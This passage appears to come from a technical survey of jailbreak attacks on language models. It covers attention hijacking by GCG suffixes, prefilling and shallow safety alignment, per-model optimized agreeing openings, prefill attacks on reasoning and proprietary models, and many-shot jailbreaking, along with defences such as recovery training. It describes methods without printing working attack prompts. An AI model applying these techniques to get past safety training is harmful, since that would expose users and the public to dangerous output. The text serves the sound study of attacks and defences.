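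When a 20-token suffix is added to a 100-token request, the original tokens carry five-sixths of the weight and the suffix carries one-sixth. If every suffix token lies at a distance D from every original token, one-sixth of the weight has to move a distance D and the rest can stay where it is. The distance between the two prompts is then √(1/6)·D, or about 0.41D. Adding the same suffix to a 1,000-token request gives about 0.14D. If the 20 new tokens had the same mix of vectors as the original 100, the distance would be zero. The distance therefore depends on how much the inserted tokens differ from the original mix, as well as on how many there are.

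The effect on attention can be much larger than one-sixth. Suppose the final position gives all the original tokens one score, and all the suffix tokens a score that is higher by s. The suffix then gets a share of the attention equal to

w = 20eˢ / (100 + 20eˢ)

and the new output is 1 − w times the old output plus w times the average of the suffix's vectors. With s = 0, the share is 17%. It is 60% with s = 2, 80% with s = 3 and 97% with s = 5. Because the scores enter as exponents, a modest advantage outweighs the suffix's small share of the prompt.

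A Lipschitz bound has to allow for the worst possible scores, which makes it enormous here. The mean-field bound that Castin and colleagues state is

‖V‖ · (1 + 3‖A‖R²) · exp(2‖A‖R²)

With ‖A‖R² = 100, the last factor alone is about 10⁸⁷. They show the exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case, but consider the bound far too pessimistic for prompts of realistic length.

For masked attention, the mean-field view doesn't cover insertions. Castin and colleagues record each token's place in the sequence as an extra coordinate and don't allow weight to move between places. The distance between two prompts is therefore infinite by definition if their weight is distributed differently over these places. This is the case for a prompt of 100 tokens and one of 120, and an infinite distance puts no limit on how much the output can change. The calculation of w avoids this problem by following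 only the final position, which attends to every token, but it holds for only one layer and gives no guarantee.

*Token Sample Complexity of Attention* (2025) extends the mean-field view. It studies how quickly attention over n tokens approaches its limit as more tokens are drawn from one fixed distribution. In that setting, additional tokens make the output more stable. This helps little with attacks, because an attacker chooses tokens from a different distribution to make the output less stable.

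### A guaranteed radius compared with distances between tokens

A different kind of guarantee starts from a model's weights. In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) added random noise to all the weights of several chat models. The models did as well as before up to a certain amount of noise, then quickly lost their abilities. The researchers call the safe region a basin. But a tiny step in the worst direction, which they found by optimization, ruined the models.

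The tolerance to random noise still yields a guarantee about the worst direction, provided that one averages over many noisy copies of the model. If the copies have an average safety score of p under noise of size σ, then moving the weights by a distance r in any direction leaves an average of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The result carries over to prompts because replacing a token has the same effect as editing that token's row in the embedding table, which is part of the weights. The distance r is then the distance between the two tokens' embeddings. For several replaced tokens, it is the square root of the sum of the squared distances.

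For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues report an average safety score of at least 0.9. The score stays above 0.5, their threshold for a safe answer, as long as r is less than 1.28σ. They give σ as 0.003 in the main text and 0.03 in the appendix, so the guaranteed radius is either 0.004 or 0.04. If an attacker replaces 20 different tokens, each with one at the same distance from the original, the guarantee holds only if that distance is at most 0.0009 or 0.009, depending on which σ is correct.

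Most tokens are much further apart than this. Chen and colleagues found that only a small fraction of substitutions are guaranteed to have a negligible effect. These include swaps among certain punctuation marks, spaces and special tokens, and between versions of a word with and without a leading space, which are of little use to an attacker. Larger models had wider basins, and the basin for Qwen2.5-32B was nearly twice as wide as the one for the 7-billion-parameter model. But doubling the radius would add few substitutions unless the tokens were also close together.

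The guarantee also applies only to an average over noisy copies, not to the model a developer deploys. Extending it to a single noisy copy requires subtracting a further term that contains the Lipschitz constant of the original, unsmoothed score, a constant the method was meant to avoid. The theorem covers only substitutions, so it doesn't apply to an appended suffix at any radius.

### Does one token matter less in a longer prompt?

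Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that replacing one symbol of an n-symbol input changes a transformer's final activation by at most a constant divided by n. The proof excludes the last symbol, but in a chatbot that is a template token the attacker doesn't control. This result seems to offer more protection, since changing 20 tokens in a prompt of 1,000 might then have little effect.

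Attacks don't fit this expectation. In Fort's experiments, a single attacked vector still controlled some of the output from 2,000 positions away. This is only a rough test because Fort could make the vector as large as needed, whereas Hahn's symbols come from a fixed list. But typed suffixes of about 20 tokens also get models to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse, even when the request is as long as the suffix or longer.

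The theorem and the attacks are compatible because the constant depends on the model's weights and can be very large. If one token among n has a score s higher than all the others, its share of the attention is eˢ/(eˢ + n − 1). With s = 10, the share is 96% at 1,000 tokens and still 18% at 100,000. It falls roughly in proportion to 1/n only when n is well above eˢ, which here is about 22,000. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) uses similar arithmetic to show that a transformer can report the first symbol of a string if that symbol's score is high enough, and that the advantage it needs grows only as the logarithm of the length. A model trained on short strings may therefore learn an advantage that is too small for longer ones.

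Another theorem by Hahn comes closer to describing an attack. It concerns transformers with hard attention, in which each head attends only to the token with the highest score. For any such transformer and any fraction below 1, one can leave that fraction of a long input free and fix the other symbols so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the free ones. The fixed symbols "capture the attention", in Hahn's phrase. Real models use soft attention, though Hahn cites evidence that their heads often concentrate on one or a few positions. The proof also relies on choosing which positions to fix, anywhere in the input, whereas a suffix has to come at the end. And the theorem shows only that most of the free symbols don't affect the output, not that an attacker can choose the output.

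### Where a suffix acts in a chat model

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, looked for this kind of capture in real models. They ran GCG on Gemma-2-2B to make 1,200 suffixes, each for a single harmful request, and tested each one on 741 requests, giving nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20–60%. They call the share of requests a suffix works on its universality.

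To find how a suffix acts, the researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix, in every layer. Almost every attack failed when the template tokens could not attend to the suffix. Blocking other groups, such as the first words of the answer, only occasionally had an effect. The template tokens might matter only because they lead the model to open with an agreement, so the researchers also wrote that opening for the model. Blocking the template tokens from attending to the suffix still stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes.

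They also tried the reverse, pairing 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same request and copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. The model then complied in most cases, although the failed prompt had not changed. It complied slightly more often when the copying extended to the first few tokens of the answer. This shows that the state of the template tokens is usually sufficient for a jailbreak. Because the copied outputs contain information from the whole prompt, the evidence tying that state to the suffix comes from the blocking experiment.

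### Measuring dominance

An attention output is a sum of contributions from individual tokens, so it is possible to work out how much of it comes from the suffix. Let Y be the total attention output at the last template token in some layer, added up over all heads, and let Y_T be the part that comes from a group of tokens T. The dominance score of the group is

D_T = (Y_T · Y) / ‖Y‖²

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. For example, if the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0, 1) and everything else (1, 0), the total is (4, 2), with a squared length of 20. The suffix scores 14/20, or 0.7, the request 0.1 and the rest 0.2. The score differs from the share of attention because it also depends on how long each token's vector is and how closely its direction matches the total's.

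Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of text appended to the same 30 harmful requests: random strings, irrelevant sentences, instructions about style, demands for a harmless opening, and a handwritten jailbreak. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes were more than 1.5 times as dominant as any of the others. In successful attacks, the request contributed very little. In one such attack, the request's influence began to fade after about the seventh layer, and the suffix dominated after about the fifteenth. The researchers describe the suffix as hijacking the template tokens.

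This adds a step to the account by Ball and colleagues, in which successful suffixes push activations against the refusal direction. That could happen if information about the harmful request stopped reaching the last position. But dominance measures only the size of the suffix's contribution, and Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open which directions the suffix strengthens and how these relate to the refusal direction.

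### Dominance and success on many requests

For each of 350 suffixes, the researchers averaged dominance over the 30 requests and compared the average with the suffix's universality. The rank correlation was highest in the later middle layers, reaching 0.55 at layer 20 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), and was absent in the first and last layers. A correlation of 0.55 means that dominance accounts for only about 30% of the variation in universality rank.

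A suffix that makes the model comply might be dominant because it succeeded. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only prompts that the model had refused, and the trend remained. Their analysis is therefore stronger evidence than the regression by Ball and colleagues.

The researchers also changed dominance directly. To increase it, they changed GCG's objective to reward attention from the template tokens to the suffix, which made the new suffixes more universal on all three models tested. To reduce it, they ranked the contributions from the user's tokens to the template tokens by attention weight and cut the top 1% to a tenth of their size. They tested this reduction on about 1,500 prompts per model with existing GCG suffixes, selected so that 60% of the attacks worked.

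| Model | Average universality: GCG / with attention reward | GCG success: before / after suppression | MMLU knowledge test: before / after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.2% / 20.9% | 60.0% / 9.3% | 56.7% / 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1% / 38.6% | 60.0% / 16.3% | 57.5% / 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% / 9.5% | 60.0% / 23.7% | 67.3% / 66.7% |

Suppression cut attack success by more than half on every model, and ratings of ordinary answers fell by no more than about two percentage points. Together with the effect of the reward, this is good evidence that strong attention to the suffix helps cause these jailbreaks, though the small gain on Qwen suggests that attention isn't always what limits a suffix. Suppression is less well tested as a defence, because the suffixes came from attacks on unprotected models. An attacker who knew about the defence could search for a suffix that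 spreads its influence over many weaker contributions. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they studied by adapting the attack to the defence.

### Whether sensitivity theory predicts the hijacking

The Lipschitz results allow for hijacking but do not predict it. They are upper limits, and for changes as large as a token swap or an added suffix, they are so high that they would also allow for a model in which every suffix failed. They also don't show which suffixes will be universal, or why GCG suffixes dominate more than a handwritten jailbreak with the same request. To predict hijacking, we would need to measure the slope and find that it was higher for the requests or models that suffixes break more easily, but Ben-Tov and colleagues measured dominance rather than slope.

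The structure of self-attention explains more than the bounds do. Because of causal masking, a suffix cannot change how the model represents the request before it. The suffix can only affect later positions, and the template tokens are the last of these before the answer. The softmax can give a few high-scoring tokens most of the attention even when the rest of the text is much longer, as in Hahn's theorem on hard attention. These two properties make hijacking possible, but only studies of trained models could show that GCG uses it and that it works against refusal.

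## Attacks that aim at the first words of the answer

The template tokens that suffixes act on come just before the first word of the answer. Each token the model writes then becomes part of its input for the next one. An image classifier has no such feedback, because it gives its label in a single step. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which leaves the rest open to attack.

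The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the request x and the tokens so far:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Suppose a chat model only agrees at the start of its answer to a harmful request 0.1% of the time, but goes on to give a full harmful answer in 80% of those cases. If it never complies after any other opening, the chance of a harmful answer is 0.001 × 0.8, or 0.08%, and the model looks safe in ordinary tests. An attacker can raise this chance without changing how the model continues after the opening. Raising the probability of the agreeing opening to 60% raises the chance of a harmful answer to 48%, and writing the opening directly, which is called prefilling, raises it to 80%.

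A second model might start by agreeing just as rarely, but have a 50% chance of switching to a refusal after each sentence. With a prefilled opening, it would finish a ten-sentence harmful answer only about 0.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues call safety training shallow if it produces the first kind of model and deep if it produces the second.

### Where safety training changes a model

Qi and colleagues compared the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their chat versions on 330 harmful requests. The chat version of Llama-2 began with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time, and the chat version of Gemma began with a single refusal phrase 96.7% of the time.

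The researchers then started the base models' answers with the opening words of a refusal. These models had no safety training. A two-word opening reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 16.4% on Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 8.7% on Gemma. A slightly longer one reduced it to 2.1% and 1.0%, respectively. Refusals in ordinary text rarely turn into help, so a model that has learned to continue text will usually continue a refusal. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by making answers more likely to open with a refusal.

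Qi and colleagues checked this by comparing the chat and base models' predictions at each token in a set of harmful answers. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ more. The divergence was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

Prefilling tested this more directly. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers without prefilling, but it gave them 42.1% of the time when its answer was prefilled with the first five tokens of a harmful one, and 57.0% of the time with the first forty. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, as the shallow account predicts. But the rate levelled off far below 100%, so safety training seems to have had some effect on later tokens too.

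The first tokens also matter when an attacker fine-tunes the model. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. With a loss function that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values and constrained later tokens only weakly, the rate rose to 4.6%.

### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, developers score the model's own answers, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal produces few harmful beginnings to penalize.

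*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on the gradient. When a model trains on an example refusal, the push on the score of each correct token is 1 minus the probability the model already gives it. For example, the push is 0.98 if the base model gives the first word of the refusal a probability of 2%, but only 0.05 for a later word that it gives 95% because the earlier words make it predictable. Lyu and colleagues prove that if every token after some position has a probability above 1 − ε, training changes the predictions there very little, both when training on example answers and in one common form of preference optimization.

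The proof needs ε to be small. In the two Llama base models measured, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the proof's upper bound on how strongly the softmax responds to its scores is 1, which is looser than the limit of 0.5 that holds for any softmax. The gradient argument plausibly explains a bias towards early tokens, but the theorem does not establish how strong that bias is in real models.

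### Training a model to turn back

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues propose training the model on answers that start badly and recover. Each of their 256 examples combined a harmful request, the first part of a harmful answer and then a refusal. The harmful part was empty half the time and otherwise up to 100 tokens long. They also mixed in ordinary instructions, paired with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve its other behaviour.

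| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffixes, two sets of requests | 36.5% and 65.6% | 18.4% and 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings, two sets of requests | 54.9% and 84.3% | 11.3% and 1.0% |

The training hardly changed the quality of ordinary answers, which a judge preferred to an older model's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. It also made the model diverge more from the base model on later tokens, so its effect reached deeper into the answer. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still made the model less safe, though often by less than before.

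Lyu and colleagues tested whether the depth of the training was what mattered. Besides prefilling, they inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal that had already begun. They compared three kinds of further training for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives attack success with harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

| Further training | Passage at the start: 25 / 100 tokens | Passage inside a refusal: 25 / 100 tokens |
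|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% / 84.3% | 76.6% / 85.8% |
| Recovery from a harmful opening | 3.8% / 20.9% | 18.4% / 34.3% |
| Recovery from the worst of several inserted passages | 6.5% / 21.2% | 2.7% / 5.9% |

More training on plain refusals left the model highly vulnerable, so the remedy's benefit comes from the recovery examples and not just from additional safety training. The other two rows show that a model can switch to a harmful answer well after its opening, and that a refusal already under way gave surprisingly little protection. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Qi and colleagues, because their method varied the length of the harmful openings used in training, while Lyu and colleagues fixed it at 50 tokens.

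Longer prefills also weaken the remedy. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested prefills of up to 2,500 tokens in *Any-Depth Alignment*. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the ordinary Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on four sets of requests, while a version trained to recover refused 47% to 61% of the time. This is a large improvement, but far from the near-perfect protection against short prefills.

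### An agreeing opening as the target of a search

A search like GCG needs a number it can improve at every step. Ideally, this would be the probability that the model gives any harmful answer, but computing that would mean adding up the probabilities of astronomically many texts. Attackers instead chose one short opening in which the model agrees to the request, and searched for a prompt that made it likely. They could compute the probability of a fixed opening in a single pass through the model, and then compute its gradient.

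Aiming at the first words works as a proxy because a model tends to continue an answer as it began. Schwinn and colleagues, who chose the same target for their embedding attacks in 2023, noted that a model that starts to agree is likely to remain in that "mode". Qi and colleagues attribute this tendency to shallow safety training.

The proxy can fail because some answers that begin with the chosen phrase are harmless, and many harmful answers begin differently. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) examined both problems in *AdvPrefix*. They ran 800 GCG attacks on four chat models and labelled the answers by hand, counting an attack as successful only if the answer was complete, realistic and on topic. About 90% of the attacks on each model failed, but in different ways. Llama-2 mostly refused outright. Gemma-2 rarely refused. It tended to produce the agreeing phrase and then stop, or to turn the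 request into something harmless.

Better optimization did not solve this problem. Prompts that made the phrase more likely led to fewer outright refusals but more incomplete and off-topic answers, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. Failures remained common even when the researchers prefilled the exact phrase, which is the best result the search could achieve. Automated judges often missed these failures. On Gemma-2, existing judges reported success rates of up to nearly 40%, when the actual rate was about 10%.

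The phrase was also harder to produce on some models than it needed to be. Llama-3 usually opens its answers with a different word, and changing the target to match made the search more successful. Zhu and colleagues then chose openings for each model, preferring those that were already fairly likely and that led to complete answers when prefilled. With these openings, GCG's success rate on Llama-3 rose from 16% to 70%. They conclude that Llama-3's safety training had not carried over to unfamiliar openings.

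### Judging the whole answer

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, removed the fixed opening from the objective. They look for the prompt x that maximizes

Σ_y P(y | x) · h(y)

where the sum covers all possible answers y and h(y) is a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is harmful. If the judge is accurate, the sum equals the probability that the model answers harmfully. The search estimates it from a few answers at a time. It has the judge score them, then changes the prompt to make those with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The old objective is a special case in which the only answer considered is the fixed opening.

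In one example from Gemma 1.1, a suffix made the agreeing phrase more than 60% likely, but the model followed it with harmless text. A search using the judged objective found a suffix that did produce a harmful answer. Switching GCG to this objective, with nothing else changed, roughly doubled its success rate on Llama 3 8B. Against a version of that model protected by circuit breakers, the success rate rose from 2% to 50%.

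A poor objective can therefore make a model look robust even when the search is strong. But when the objective is a judge's score, the search may find answers that fool the judge.

### Prefilling on newer models

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 23 kinds of prefilled opening on 50 open models, including many from 2025. On most of the large models, nearly every one of 179 harmful requests succeeded with at least one opening. Part of that success comes from the number of attempts, since five versions of each opening gave every request 115 chances. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 83% of requests when the researchers simply asked 115 times. But the best single kind of opening still succeeded on 74% to more than 90% of requests on most of the six large models they compared in detail. Larger models were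 generally no more resistant than smaller ones in the same family.

A general agreeing phrase, however, succeeded only 19.6% of the time on average across those six models. Adding the topic of the request raised this to 47.1%, and more elaborate openings did even better. Agreement alone no longer determines the rest of the answer as reliably as it did on Llama-2. Developers may have trained newer models to recover from this well-known opening, as Zhu and colleagues suspected, but not from openings in general.

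Proprietary models can have the same weakness when their interface allows prefilling. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of a harmful answer. When they inserted the template tokens that normally open the model's turn into the middle of the answer, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. The harmful text was in the model's input in both cases, so the model had the information it needed to refuse, but without the template tokens it had no position at which it had learned to do so. This fits the attention experiments on GCG suffixes, in which the template tokens were also critical.

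Training can also strengthen refusals later in an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much safety training lowers the log-probability of each token in a harmful answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average reduction was 3.3 with the baseline method and 9.0 with training in stages. If these are natural logarithms, even the baseline made a typical token about 27 times less likely. Safety training can therefore have a substantial effect beyond the opening, so whether it is "shallow" is a matter of degree.

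### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before the answer, so the first token they produce is not the first token of the answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for the point at which the outcome, refusal or compliance, becomes fixed. They cut chains of thought after each sentence, let the model continue ten times from each cut, and measured how much the outcomes varied. For each model, they used 32 requests that it sometimes refused and sometimes complied with, depending on its reasoning.

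In a small Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied or refused. On one request, the model complied nearly every time when the opening sentence treated the question as the model's own problem, and refused every time when it said someone else was asking. The same sentences had similar effects on a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually. GPT-OSS-20B was trained to reason about safety rules, while the distilled models had no documented safety training of their own. The distilled models are therefore better evidence of how a model commits to complying or refusing than of where safety training acts.

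In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a measure of refusal in the activations of the same two distilled models dropped at the first token of the reasoning. Prefilling a single word about safety reduced harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5% on the Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% on the Qwen model. Longer safety phrases didn't consistently reduce them further. A trained vector in the same position reduced the rates to 2.2% and 4.8%. Position mattered a great deal, because a vector trained in the same way but placed before the user's request didn't help. With the first vector in place, GCG still succeeded on 25.3% and 16.0% of requests.

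In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found the drop in a different place. In poorly aligned reasoning models, including these two, the refusal score stayed high through most of the reasoning and fell at the last few tokens before the reply. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop. Disabling about 3% of the attention heads reduced attack success below 10%. The two studies may disagree because they measured refusal differently, one by averaging over all layers and the other from the last layer alone. Since changes at either point made the models safer, the outcome probably doesn't depend on one point alone.

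Reasoning can give some protection against prefilling. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, only 25% of requests succeeded with any of the openings tried. When they bypassed the reasoning and prefilled the reply, at least 99% did. Several other models produced the harmful content in their reasoning and then refused in the reply. The researchers counted these as successes because the harmful content was usually well organized, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code.

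Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, use commitment as a defence. They trained models to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and only then a reply. Across five sets of multi-turn attacks, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% on Qwen3-8B. The training mostly changed the tokens of the assessment and decision, so its effect was still concentrated near the start of the output. It also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On one test, Llama's rate of such refusals rose from 10.0% to 20.4%. An attacker who can prefill the output could presumably write the decision too.

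### A new cause or an easier target

For prefilling, commitment looks like a new cause. The attacker only has to put ordinary words where the model treats them as its own earlier output, and needs no gradient, small perturbation or pattern that people cannot see. The theory of scarce data comes closest to predicting this, because safety training contains few answers that begin badly. But 256 examples of recovery from such beginnings were enough to stop most 40-token prefills. Schmidt's theorem is about needing many more examples of the same kind, whereas here the training had almost no examples of one kind.

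Most attackers who use suffixes cannot write the model's answer themselves, so they have to find an input that makes a harmful opening likely. Commitment does not explain why a string of odd tokens can do that. It does make the task easier, because the model tends to continue a harmful opening once it has begun, and producing a short, common opening takes far less control over the output than producing a whole answer.

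The remedy's results fit this division. Recovery training reduced the success of 40-token prefills by 92%, but reduced the success of GCG by only 50% on one set of requests and 71% on the other. Suffixes also seem to do more than produce the opening. When Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote the opening themselves, blocking the suffix's influence on the template tokens still stopped many attacks. Some of the remaining GCG successes could still depend on commitment, if they began with openings unlike those in the recovery training.

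A model that could revise its first words after writing later ones would provide another test. In *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) propose a method that adjusts all the tokens of an answer together, and they argue that it allows recovery from a harmful start. But scores from a separate reward model guide the adjustments, so any improvement could come from those scores instead of the freedom to revise.

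The product rule suggests a simpler measurement. For attacks that work through a particular opening, the chance of success is

P(opening | request, suffix) · P(harmful answer | request, suffix, opening)

The image theories are about the first factor, and commitment is about the second. Researchers could run the same suffix search before and after recovery training and report the two factors separately. The attacks by Zhu and colleagues on Gemma-2 suggest that the second factor can be low even when the first is not, because GCG could still produce the agreeing phrase but seldom a harmful answer. A low attack success rate on such a model would not mean that it had become less sensitive to adversarial suffixes.

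## Long prompts filled with examples of compliance

An attacker can also use a whole invented conversation, instead of a few prefilled words, to exploit a model's tendency to continue as it began. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues placed a harmful request after a dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another. After a handful of these examples, or "shots", the models usually still refused the final request, but after hundreds they often complied. The attack became practical in 2023, when the longest prompts that models could accept grew from about 4,000 tokens to a million or more.

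On four categories of harmful request, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers at most about 1% of the time after eight examples of compliance, and between 39% and 73% of the time after 205. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B all adopted a psychopathic persona when answering yes-or-no questions after about 128 examples. Developers have since replaced these models. The researchers drew the examples at random from a large collection, so the attack involved no search for effective wording.

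### A power law in the number of examples

Success rates reveal little when nearly every attempt fails, so Anil and colleagues mostly measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the harmful answer. This is the logarithm of the answer's probability with the sign reversed, and it falls to zero as the probability approaches 1. Averaged over many questions and random draws of examples, it followed

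NLL(n) = C·n^(−α) + K

where n is the number of examples, α measures how fast the model learns from them, and K is a floor. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes, with intercept log C and slope −α. With α = 0.5, for instance, using four times as many examples always halves the NLL.

For yes-or-no questions, the NLL converts directly to the probability of the unwanted answer. It is harder to interpret for longer answers, because it measures the likelihood of one exact text and can stay in the hundreds even after many examples. Some of the decrease in NLL may come from the model picking up the style of the examples rather than from a weaker tendency to refuse.

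The base model behind Claude 2.0 produced curves of the same form on six harmless tasks, including trivia and logic questions. Anil and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning. The shared form is weak evidence by itself, since different processes can produce a power law. But larger models, which tend to learn better from harmless examples, also tended to need fewer harmful ones, which strengthens the case.

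### What safety training did to the line

Ordinary safety training raised the intercept but did not flatten the slope. The researchers then trained models to give harmless answers to attacks with up to ten examples and tested them on attacks with up to 30, and again only the intercept changed.

With a fixed slope, an attacker can always compensate by adding examples. If training doubles C, the attacker needs 2^(1/α) times as many, which is four times as many if α = 0.5 and about a thousand times as many if α = 0.1. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's summary of the research, says this kind of training "merely delayed the jailbreak". But requiring a thousand times as many examples would still protect a model that couldn't accept such a long prompt.

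### Examples as evidence about the source

A common explanation of in-context learning is that a model infers what kind of source its text comes from. Its training text came from many kinds of writer, and it can predict the next words better if it identifies the kind it is reading. Suppose there are only two candidates, a cautious assistant that refuses harmful requests and a compliant one that answers them. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the compliant source after n independent examples are

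odds(n) = prior odds · rⁿ

The likelihood ratio r is how many times more probable each example is if the source is compliant than if it is not. If the prior odds of compliance are 1 to 1,000,000 and r = 2, the odds are still only about 1 to 1,000 after 10 examples. They are about even after 20, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and about 1,000 to 1 in favour of compliance after 30. With weaker evidence, such as r = 1.1, the odds take 145 examples to become even.

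This account explains why safety training might only delay the attack. If training lowers the prior odds to one in a billion but leaves r at 2, the attacker needs just ten more examples. It also explains why the variety of examples mattered. Examples about discrimination alone did not get Claude 2.0 to comply with requests about deception, but a mixture from every category except deception did. Examples on one topic fit a source that complies only on that topic almost as well as they fit a source that complies on everything.

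As Anil and colleagues note, Wolf and colleagues had already concluded in 2023 that if a model infers its source in this way, some sufficiently long prompt can elicit any behaviour the model is capable of.

### Why a fixed ratio predicts the wrong curve

Once the odds clearly favour the compliant source, the NLL in this example is about 10⁶/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0009 after 30 examples and about 10⁻¹² after 60. A power law with α = 1 and no floor would only halve the NLL between 30 and 60 examples. Under a power law, once compliance is likely, the odds grow by a constant factor each time the number of examples doubles, not each time one is added. With α = 1, the 101st example multiplies the odds by only 1.01.

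Bayes' rule can still produce a power law if r differs between questions. Suppose the values of r run from 1 to 4, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, and the odds of compliance start at one to a million on every question. After 20 examples, refusal is still more likely on half of the questions, after 40 on a quarter, and after 80 on an eighth. These questions account for nearly all of the average NLL, so the average halves with each doubling of n. This is a power law with α = 1, even though the NLL for each question eventually falls exponentially. If more questions had values of r close to 1, α would be smaller.

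The same mixture reproduces the effect of safety training. Lowering the prior odds to one in a billion multiplies the average NLL by about 2.2 whenever n is above about 20, which raises the intercept without changing the slope. Plotting the NLL for individual questions would test this explanation, because each curve should fall much faster than the average.

Another possibility is that models learn imperfectly and give each new example less weight. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model the log-odds of an unwanted persona as

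log-odds = b + γ·N^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples, b is the prior log-odds and γ is the strength of the evidence. An ideal learner has α = 0. With α = 0.5, four times as many examples provide only twice as much evidence. The formula predicted the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B on five personas with an average correlation of 0.98, using up to 128 examples and settings left out of the fit. Bigelow and colleagues also found that adding a suitable vector to the model's activations shifted the log-odds by a roughly constant amount, as a change of prior would.

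They took the discount from the power law in earlier work, so it describes the slower learning without explaining it. The formula also doesn't fully reproduce that power law, because if the log-odds grow as a power of N, the NLL eventually falls faster than any power law. The difference is largest when the unwanted answer is almost certain, where a change from 99% to 99.99% barely affects a correlation between probabilities.

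Anil and colleagues propose a mechanism that involves no inference about sources. In their toy model, a single attention head averages one vector from each of n examples and passes the result to the rest of the network. The variance of this average shrinks as 1/n, so the gap between the expected chance of success and its limit also shrinks as 1/n. Like the regression-based theory of adversarial training, the toy model includes nothing that represents a harmful source. However, it always gives an exponent of 1, while the measured exponents vary with model size. Anil and colleagues left tests in real models to later work.

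### A Bayesian law compared with its rivals

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the account into a formula that can be fitted to data. With two kinds of source, the probability of the next example after n earlier ones is

p(n) = (ρ₊·P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋·P₋^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₊·P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋·P₋^(Kn))

Here ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the prior probabilities of the source that produced the examples and of the alternative, and P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities they assign to such an example. K, which is unrelated to the floor in the power law, measures how efficiently the model learns from each example. The likelihood ratio per example is therefore (P₊/P₋)^K. If P₊ is 0.8, P₋ is 0.4, K is 1 and the prior odds are one to a million, the probability of another such example starts at 0.4, reaches about 0.6 after 20 examples and levels off at 0.8.

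Arora and colleagues compared this law with an ordinary power law, a "bounded" power law that flattens when there are few examples, and an S-shaped logistic curve. They used small transformers trained on artificial text, and seven chat models that had 1 to 405 billion parameters. The table gives each law's typical error as a fraction of the average probability.

| Law | Artificial text, fitted to all points | Artificial text, predicted from the first 5% of points | Chat models |
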